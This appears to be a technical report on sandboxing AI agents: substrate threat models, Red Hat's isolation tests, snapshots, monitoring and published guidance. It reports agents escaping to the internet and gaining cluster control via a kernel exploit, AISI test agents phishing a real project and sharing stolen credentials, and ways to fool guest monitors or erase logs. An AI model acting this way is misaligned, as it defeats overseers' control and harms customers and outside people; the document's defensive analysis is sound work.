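A read-only store would have prevented both July problems, because agents could not have left notes in it and it would have had no internet connection for them to use. The request step in Keirstead's proposal is weaker. If an outside agent receives requests and fetches packages, a hostile workload could try to mislead that agent or hide data in the requests. A fixed collection that people load before the test begins avoids this risk.

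OpenAI acknowledged The Stack's questions but did not answer them. Its technical report says the internal service was meant to be more reliable and to let agents install packages with less direct contact with outside sites. OpenAI says its controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time. By removing the service from the environment, OpenAI conceded much of Keirstead's point. But it hasn't accepted that every workload can do without a live connection, since it still offers some research workloads a controlled web cache, with live fetching in individually approved cases.

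Keirstead has the better argument for a fixed test like this one. The testers wrote or chose the tasks, so they can find out which packages the tasks require. His argument is weaker for a commercial coding agent, whose users may ask it to install almost anything. The operator of such an agent probably needs a live service and must then limit what the service can reach.

### Red Hat's test of two kinds of sandbox

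Red Hat, which sells the Kubernetes platform OpenShift, published a small comparison in July 2026. It ran the same coding agent with the same model in three set-ups:

- a Kata microVM with no filtering of network traffic
- an ordinary container with NVIDIA's OpenShell, an application-level sandbox that uses Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy
- OpenShell inside a Kata microVM

The OpenShell policy allowed traffic to the model's address and nowhere else.

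In the first test, a command sent the agent's environment variables, which can include access keys, to a program listening elsewhere in the cluster. The second test used a known Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary process alter the kernel's copy of a file the process is only allowed to read. Containers built from the same image share this copy, so Red Hat started a new container from the same image on the same machine to check whether the file was altered there too.

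| Attack | MicroVM only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to an unlisted address | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Altering another container's file through the kernel | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The second row is more informative because all of OpenShell's protections were on and none of them helped. Each relies on the kernel to behave correctly. Red Hat adds that OpenShell's proxy and supervisor share a kernel with the workload, so a more targeted attack might corrupt the program that enforces the rules. The microVM protected against this particular flaw because the guest did not share the host's copy of the file.

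The first row compares a set-up that had a network rule with one that had none. An operator can also add such a rule when using a microVM, and Kubernetes can filter a workload's traffic itself. The result therefore shows that somebody has to restrict egress, but not that OpenShell is the right tool.

Red Hat also skipped the model and ran the hostile command directly. It presents this as the stricter test because it assumes the model has already been fooled, and that is fair when testing a boundary. But Red Hat chose two attacks that together showed the need for two products, one of which it sells. It tried only one kernel flaw, did not attack the hypervisor, and did not report the effect on speed or memory use. The first attack also used a forbidden destination, and Red Hat did not test an attack like the one on Cowork, in which the data goes to an allowed address.

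### What a stronger substrate would have changed

A microVM around the package service would probably have confined the kernel exploit of 19 July, because the agents would have gained administrator rights only on the guest, not on the machine beneath it. In Red Hat's second test, a microVM did confine the effects of a kernel flaw. In these cases the substrate determined how far the damage spread, and no rule inside the container could have done the same job.

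The Cowork leak would have happened on any substrate. The message board and the agents' exit to the internet would have happened too, however well OpenAI had isolated the agents themselves. Isolation against hostile code requires a strong substrate, but that is not enough once the workload is connected to anything.

The package service had a substrate too, and better isolation there would have kept the agents off the internet. This doesn't support the stronger claim, because the isolation it lacked was a limit on its own network access, which is a matter of policy. Since the agents' isolation depended on the service's, a description of an agent's own sandbox isn't enough to show how isolated the agent is. The operator has to work out what each connected service could reach if an attacker controlled it, and then do the same for whatever that service is connected to.

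## What must a threat model of the substrate cover?

A threat model of the substrate must list what the operator wants to protect, who might attack it and what they start with. For each layer, it must then state what a failure would expose, which control prevents that, how the operator knows the control works, and what the operator still takes on trust. An operator who hasn't listed what to protect can trace every connection out of the sandbox without knowing which ones matter.

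### What needs protecting

Most deployments have five assets:

- the host, including its files, its kernel and its power to run other workloads
- neighbouring workloads, including their data and their share of the machine
- credentials, including those that the workload can use but not read
- model weights, if the workload can reach a machine that holds them
- logs, which have to be complete and still exist when someone needs them

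An agent's credentials often matter more than its host because they give access to other systems. A disposable virtual machine, for example, is worth little to an attacker unless it holds a key to something like the company's customer database. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice is to count access keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if compromised.

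Weights are mainly a concern for AI laboratories, since most agents call a model that runs elsewhere. In October 2026 three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies flag two channels, one for copying weights and one for running a model unmonitored. The second gives an agent help from another model that nobody is watching, even though it involves no theft.

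Logs must be kept long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. The tip went unnoticed for 72 days. An operator who deletes logs after 30 days would have had no record of it left to investigate.

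### Who might attack

| Adversary | What they start with | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | An account, and a free choice of prompts, files and code | Attack the host or other customers from their own session |
| Agent steered by injected text | An honest user's files and access | Send files out, or plant code that runs later |
| Agent exceeding its authority | The access its task needs, and many attempts | Get around a restriction that blocks the task |
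| Cooperating agents | Several environments with different access | Pass secrets or discoveries between environments |
| Neighbouring tenant | Another workload on the same hardware | Pick up leaks, or use up shared resources |
| The host's operator | The host's software, and perhaps the machine itself | Read or change the guest |
| Supplier | Code or firmware that the operator installs | Weaken a boundary before any agent runs |

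The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a March 2026 framework for scoring sandboxes, leaves out causes such as prompt injection, hallucination and misalignment because a sandbox limits what an agent can do, whatever leads it to attempt something harmful. This is right about the boundary itself, since memory protection works equally well against a hijacked agent and a malicious customer.

The adversaries differ in what they can do. A malicious user can supply their own access key, as the attacker did in the Cowork leak, and can return with a new account after a ban. An agent that merely exceeds its authority usually has no outside accomplice to receive the data. Cooperating agents can split a job so that no single agent does anything suspicious. The host's operator controls the layer beneath the isolation boundary, so an ordinary virtual machine gives no protection from them.

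Published lists of threats tend to leave out at least one party. Anthropic sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers, which omits the host's operator, a role Anthropic often fills itself. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes insiders who use an agent to exceed their own authority, and harmful errors that involve no adversary.

The October practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. They count a prompt injection as an instruction, so a hijacked agent falls outside the definition. The Mitiga executive calls this a blind spot. A threat model of the substrate has to include both misbehaving and hijacked agents because both can exploit the same kernel flaw, though the distinction may help laboratories report the two separately.

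### Is it too pessimistic to assume a hostile administrator?

The safest starting assumption is that the adversary can run any code inside the environment with administrator rights. This can seem excessive, because most sessions involve no attacker, only tasks such as fixing a bug or tidying a spreadsheet, and the model would refuse many harmful requests.

As part of normal use, coding agents run arbitrary code and install packages whose installers run strangers' code. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, reports in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that it sometimes gained full control of an agent's environment just by asking the agent to install a package. A second model that reviews commands often approves such requests because developers install packages all the time.

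An agent is less certain to have administrator rights, but many products grant them, and an agent without them may need only one flaw in the guest's kernel to gain them. An operator who assumes the agent has only ordinary rights therefore has to keep every guest kernel free of such flaws. Putting the important controls outside the guest is usually easier.

The assumption also need not make the agent interrupt the user more often, since it only concerns where the controls are. Anthropic publishes a reference container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, without asking for approval of each action.

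The objection has some force because a worst-case assumption doesn't include probabilities, so an operator can't use it to judge whether a control is worth adding. It can also distract from ordinary accidents, for which a backup is more useful than a stronger boundary. An operator can choose the boundary based on the worst case and decide what to put inside it based on expected everyday use.

### What each layer would expose

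| Layer | Interface exposed | What a failure exposes | Control | Evidence that it works | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container environment | System calls that the filter allows | The kernel and everything that shares it | Few rights, a strict filter, no sensitive host folders | Forbidden operations fail from inside | The shared kernel has no usable flaw |
| Virtual machine boundary | The hypervisor and imitated devices | The host and its other guests | A small monitor with restrictions around it | Malformed device requests from a test guest do no harm | The hypervisor has no usable flaw |
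| Shared hardware | Caches, predictors and memory chips | Neighbours' secrets, and messages between agents | Separate cores or hosts, and updates | Two test guests can't signal at a useful speed | Unknown leaks are slow |
| Devices and firmware | Cards that the guest controls directly | Host memory, and later tenants | An IOMMU, signed firmware, reinstallation | Firmware hashes match before and after use | The manufacturer's firmware is sound |
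| Network and services | Every permitted destination | Files, and whatever the service can reach | Denial by default, with checks on account and request type | Test connections that should fail do fail | Services do only what the operator thinks |
| Storage and snapshots | Disks, saved memory and package caches | Earlier users' data, and old flaws | A fresh copy for each session, destroyed afterwards | A marker left in one session never appears in another | Deletion is complete |
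| Control plane | Commands that create, change or stop environments | Every environment it manages | No route from the workload, and narrow rights for each host | The control plane refuses a host's test credential for other hosts | Administrators' own machines are safe |
| Resource limits | Processor time, memory, disk and network | Availability for the host and neighbours | Limits that the host enforces | Load tests reach each limit without slowing neighbours | The limits cover everything shared |
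| Updates | Flaws that are public but still present | Whatever the flawed layer protected | Fast restarts and short sessions | The age of the oldest running kernel | Vendors learn of flaws before attackers do |
| Monitoring | Event feeds and the log store | The ability to notice any other failure | Logs outside the guest, and a stop when they go silent | Timed drills with a staged breach | Somebody acts on the alerts |

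Operators can easily mistake a written rule for evidence that the rule is enforced. The SC Media commentary *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* recommends checking that attempted violations fail. For example, an operator might set a proxy address in the environment variables and confirm that the agent's usual programs go through the proxy. But according to the taxonomy, a program can ignore this setting and open its own connection. The useful test is to run a program that tries to bypass the proxy.

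*Containing the Autonomous Operator* lists the Kubernetes control plane among its trusted components. This assumption is common, but OpenAI's agents gained control of a cluster in July 2026, so an operator needs to know how much one escape would expose. That depends on the credential every host holds to connect to the control plane. An escape exposes only one host if the credential covers just that host's own guests, but an escape from any host exposes the whole service if the credential can read all the cluster's secrets.

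### What survives a session

A sandbox that runs for weeks collects downloaded packages, generated scripts, cached passwords and code from finished projects. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that whoever takes over the agent gets all of this. The guide suggests either creating a new environment for each task or rebuilding the environment regularly, such as once a week for a virtual machine.

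Operators often make new environments quickly by cloning a snapshot, a saved copy of a guest's disk and sometimes its memory. nicolas-dorriere.fr's *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* gives this as the pattern for a coding agent with many customers: clone a base snapshot for each session, and destroy the clone when the session closes. This clears what the last customer left behind but brings some problems of its own:

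- A password in the snapshot appears in every clone.
- Clones of saved memory begin with the same random-number state, so two customers' sessions could create the same "secret" key unless the guest refreshes that state.
- A snapshot from before a security update restores the old flaw each time someone uses it.

Destroying the guest also doesn't undo changes the workload made outside it. Destroying a microVM removes the agent's processes, but a script the agent wrote to a shared project folder remains. Anthropic expects a similar problem with agents' saved memory and instruction files, because an agent reloads any instruction injected into them every time it starts. The rule "destroy after use" therefore has to cover everything the session could write to.

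### Exhausted machines and late updates

A workload can harm its neighbours by using up shared resources, without reading anything. The taxonomy requires limits enforced from outside the sandbox. It doesn't count billing quotas, which don't stop one session from filling the memory. Less obvious shared resources include the pool of spare guests and the disk space for logs. If a log overwrites its oldest entries when full, a workload can erase the record of its earlier actions by flooding the log.

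Updates are late by at least the sum of three delays:

$$T = t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{drain}}$$

The vendor takes *t*<sub>fix</sub> to release a fix after the flaw becomes known, the operator takes *t*<sub>test</sub> to test it, and *t*<sub>drain</sub> is the wait for running sessions to end so that the host can restart. Operators tend to overlook *t*<sub>drain</sub>. Firecracker, as its developers described it in 2020, can't move a running guest to another server, so a customer who keeps a session open for a month can keep a host unpatched for that long. Limiting session length therefore improves security by capping *t*<sub>drain</sub>.

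### Watching a guest from outside

Any virtual machine can hide an agent from security software on the host, as Cowork's does. A monitor can be put in three places, each with a different weakness.

A monitor inside the guest can record every command, but an agent with administrator rights can switch it off or feed it false events. A monitor on the host is safe until the agent escapes the guest, but it records mostly traffic volumes, destinations and processor use. Connected services also keep records. For example, a code-hosting site records which changes arrived under the agent's credential, and the agent normally can't edit that history. The Mitiga executive points out that the October practices list the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor but omit these identity records.

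The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering. With such a policy, the host can shut down any guest whose monitor stops signaling. This catches a crash or clumsy sabotage, but a capable attacker could keep the monitor signaling while suppressing the events it should report.

The practices also suggest canaries, which are decoys, such as a fake password, that no legitimate task would touch. The operator doesn't need to observe the guest, because the alarm goes off at the service where someone tries to use the password.

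### A cloud service that runs coding agents

Suppose a company runs 100,000 coding sessions a day for many customers. Each lasts an hour on average, so about 4,200 run at once. At 100 per host, the company needs 42 hosts. The figures are invented, but a service like this has to consider all seven adversaries.

A customer asks for a bug fix in a private repository, and the session proceeds as follows:

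1. The control plane picks a host and clones a clean snapshot into a new microVM. The host has no model weights.
2. A proxy outside the guest receives a token that is valid for this repository and expires after an hour. The guest never holds the token.
3. The host's network rules allow the model, a read-only package store and the code-hosting site, and nothing else.
4. The agent installs a package whose installer is hostile. The installer becomes administrator in the guest.
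5. The session ends. The host destroys the guest's memory and disk, and the control plane revokes the token.

Between the last two steps, the attacker can read everything in the guest, including the customer's source code, but can send it only to permitted destinations. The package store accepts no uploads, but the code-hosting site does, so the proxy must check which account and repository each request targets. Even then, the attacker can use the token to add malicious code to the customer's own repository.

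The host and the other 99 sessions are safe unless the attacker can also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the monitor or the hardware. If the attacker does escape, narrow host credentials limit the damage to those 99 sessions and protect the roughly 4,100 on other hosts. The host's network records survive the attack on the guest. Anything the guest reported after step 4 is suspect.

The malicious change to the repository also survives, because it is on another company's servers. No substrate can remove it, so someone has to catch it in review. This customer's risk depends mostly on the token's permissions, while the company's depends mostly on the boundary. A company that considers only its own risk could buy excellent microVMs and still leave its customers with tokens that grant far too much access.

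Data can also leave through the agent's reply to the user. NVIDIA's red team found agents that held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. Even when network rules blocked direct theft, the team could often prompt an agent to reveal the credentials in the chat. The company in this example avoids this by limiting each session to one user and keeping the token out of the guest.

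How long sessions keep running on unpatched hosts depends partly on session length. If testing a kernel fix takes a day, 100,000 sessions start on unpatched hosts in the meantime. With an eight-hour limit, the last of these sessions ends eight hours after testing finishes.

### One user's laptop

On a laptop, the user, the host's operator and the owner of the data are usually the same person. No strangers' workloads share the machine, and the main assets to protect are the owner's files and credentials.

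Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* defends against three failures: an agent helping to configure a login reads a password file to save the user a step, someone plants a request for cloud credentials in an incoming report, or a session inherits access keys from the user's environment variables. None of these requires a kernel flaw, so a process sandbox that hides credential files and starts with an empty environment would deal with most of the risk.

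The control plane is mainly the coding tool and its settings, so protecting the tool's configuration files is especially important. The owner can't rely on an operations team to notice a breach or rebuild the environment. A laptop that also holds an employer's production keys is closer to the cloud case, so a separate virtual machine makes more sense there.

### A laboratory testing a model with strong cyber skills

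When a laboratory tests an agent's hacking skills, it asks the agent to attack things and often turns off safeguards to measure what the agent can do. The main adversaries then become an agent that exceeds its authority and agents that cooperate with each other. The assets to protect also include people outside the laboratory.

NeuralTrust reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test runs, so at most about 16% of runs were affected. In the most serious case, an agent tried to compromise a real open-source project using fake identities and targeted phishing. AISI stresses that no agent escaped a sandbox, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The sandbox worked as configured but did not protect people outside it.

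CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes a stricter arrangement for agents that practise attacks. Each harness runs in its own disposable virtual machine, with containers inside for the agents and the software they test. Riskier work gets a separate cloud account. Simulated systems replace production ones, and credentials are for testing only and easy to revoke. Limits apply to time, spending and the number of parallel agents. When an agent reaches a limit, its action fails and a person has to approve any increase. A supervisor outside the agent's sandbox keeps a log that the agent can't alter.

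CrowdStrike says none of its attacking agents has escaped, but it doesn't say how many runs that covers, and it sells security products. The design is still sensible, especially the use of simulated targets. A laboratory that doesn't need live internet access can block it, which removes the route by which AISI's agents reached outsiders.

### How small chances add up

If a boundary fails with probability *p* in each run and *n* runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

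$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If each run has, for illustration, a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million runs is 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 63%. The cloud service above would reach a million runs in ten days. To keep that chance below 1% over a million runs, it would need a failure rate of about one in a hundred million per run.

A developer who starts 50 runs on each of 250 working days makes 12,500 runs a year and has about a 1.2% chance of a failure. The vendor of a tool with 100,000 such users should expect about 1,250 failures a year, so it can't reasonably accept the same per-run risk that a single developer can.

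Testing is unlikely to show that a boundary is this good. If *n* independent runs produce no failure, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of up to about

$$p = \frac{3}{n}$$

so evidence for one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Even that would only describe runs like the ones in the test.

The assumption that attempts are independent fails when an agent learns from its failed attempts. Suppose its chance of success on attempt *k* is *k* in a million. After 1,000 attempts, it has about a 39% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with 0.1% if the chance had stayed at one in a million. An operator who counts the 1,000 attempts as one run will badly underestimate the risk.

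When agents share findings, the expected number of failures can rise even if a first failure is no more likely. NeuralTrust reports that in AISI's tests, agents in separate test samples found each other and shared stolen credentials. Suppose a million runs happen one after another, and once one finds a flaw, every later run uses it. The chance of at least one failure stays at 63%, but the expected number of failures rises from one to about *n*/*e*, or 368,000, if nobody intervenes. If the agents also share partial findings, the first failure becomes more likely too.

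Dependence between runs doesn't always raise the chance of a first failure. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the hypervisor has a flaw that every run would trigger, the chance of any failure in a million runs is still one in a million, but if the flaw exists, every run fails. Operators should remove writable storage that runs share, clear agents' memories between tests, and stop every run when one agent escapes.

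### What published guidance requires

NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance for coding agents requires three controls: blocking network traffic except to known-good destinations, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking changes to any of the agent's configuration files, even if the user approves them. It recommends a separate kernel but doesn't require one. It describes gVisor as better than a fully shared kernel, but with guarantees "different and potentially weaker" than those of full virtualization.

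NVIDIA acknowledges that kernel flaws remain after an operator applies the mandatory controls. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026) reports an example, the kernel exploit in Red Hat's test. NVIDIA's later post doesn't tighten the rule, since it accepts Docker, OpenShell or a virtual machine if the operator has hardened it against escape.

Others require a stronger boundary. Since July, OpenAI has required a microVM for every workload in one of its research environments, and CrowdStrike gives every harness a virtual machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* allows either gVisor or Kata Containers.

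Official guidance is broader. In May 2026 six agencies from five countries, including CISA (2026), released the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which sorts the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists isolation among its recommendations, along with threat modelling and continuous monitoring. The NCSC's August advice calls for "robust" sandboxes in higher-risk deployments, a term that leaves a lot to the operator's judgement. It also calls for separating the agent's execution from its supporting infrastructure and from the model.

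The October practices recommend single-use infrastructure where possible and a strict list of allowed network destinations behind a monitored gateway. They also advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That expectation makes a shared kernel hard to justify, because a single vulnerability in it may be enough for an agent to break out of its isolation.

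A more detailed US standard is still some way off. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project is adapting the government's general catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies now call "super intelligence". On 20 October 2026, the project page listed its versions for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed.

The taxonomy scores sandboxes instead of setting one rule. It rates seven layers, from compute isolation to logging, for strength:

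| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | An agent that runs directly on the owner's system |
| 1 | The workload can get around it | A proxy setting that programs may ignore |
| 2 | Separate software enforces it, and the operator can change it | A container with namespaces and resource limits |
| 3 | A kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A system-call filter; gVisor also gets this score |
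| 4 | Hardware enforces it, or the resource is absent | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network device |

A product's scores form a "fingerprint" such as 4/4/4/0/2/-/2. The fourth score, for the network layer, is zero, so the workload can send data anywhere even though the product has a strong boundary around it.

The scores are less reliable for fine comparisons. A container with a system-call filter can score 3 for compute isolation, the same as gVisor, although an attacker usually has to get past a second kernel to escape gVisor. A confidential virtual machine scores 4, like a microVM, although its extra protection is for the guest, not the host. A hypervisor can also still be attacked, although readers may take a 4 to mean that it can't.

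TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains that the taxonomy treats data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers each score at least 2. Cowork would probably have passed at its release, but files still left through an approved address. The taxonomy separately scores how detailed a control is, which distinguishes a list of destinations from a check on each request, so readers need both scores.

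According to the same article, most of the 26 product scores come from documentation, not tests. The article also says the taxonomy omits how fast an operator notices a breach and what happens next, both of which the October practices cover.

Much of the disagreement over whether to require a separate kernel comes from considering different deployments. NVIDIA is mainly concerned with a developer whose agent reads text planted by an attacker, who would normally try an open network connection or a startup file before a kernel exploit. Recommending a separate kernel is defensible in that case, but it should be mandatory for a service that runs strangers' code side by side or a laboratory whose agents are good at finding flaws.
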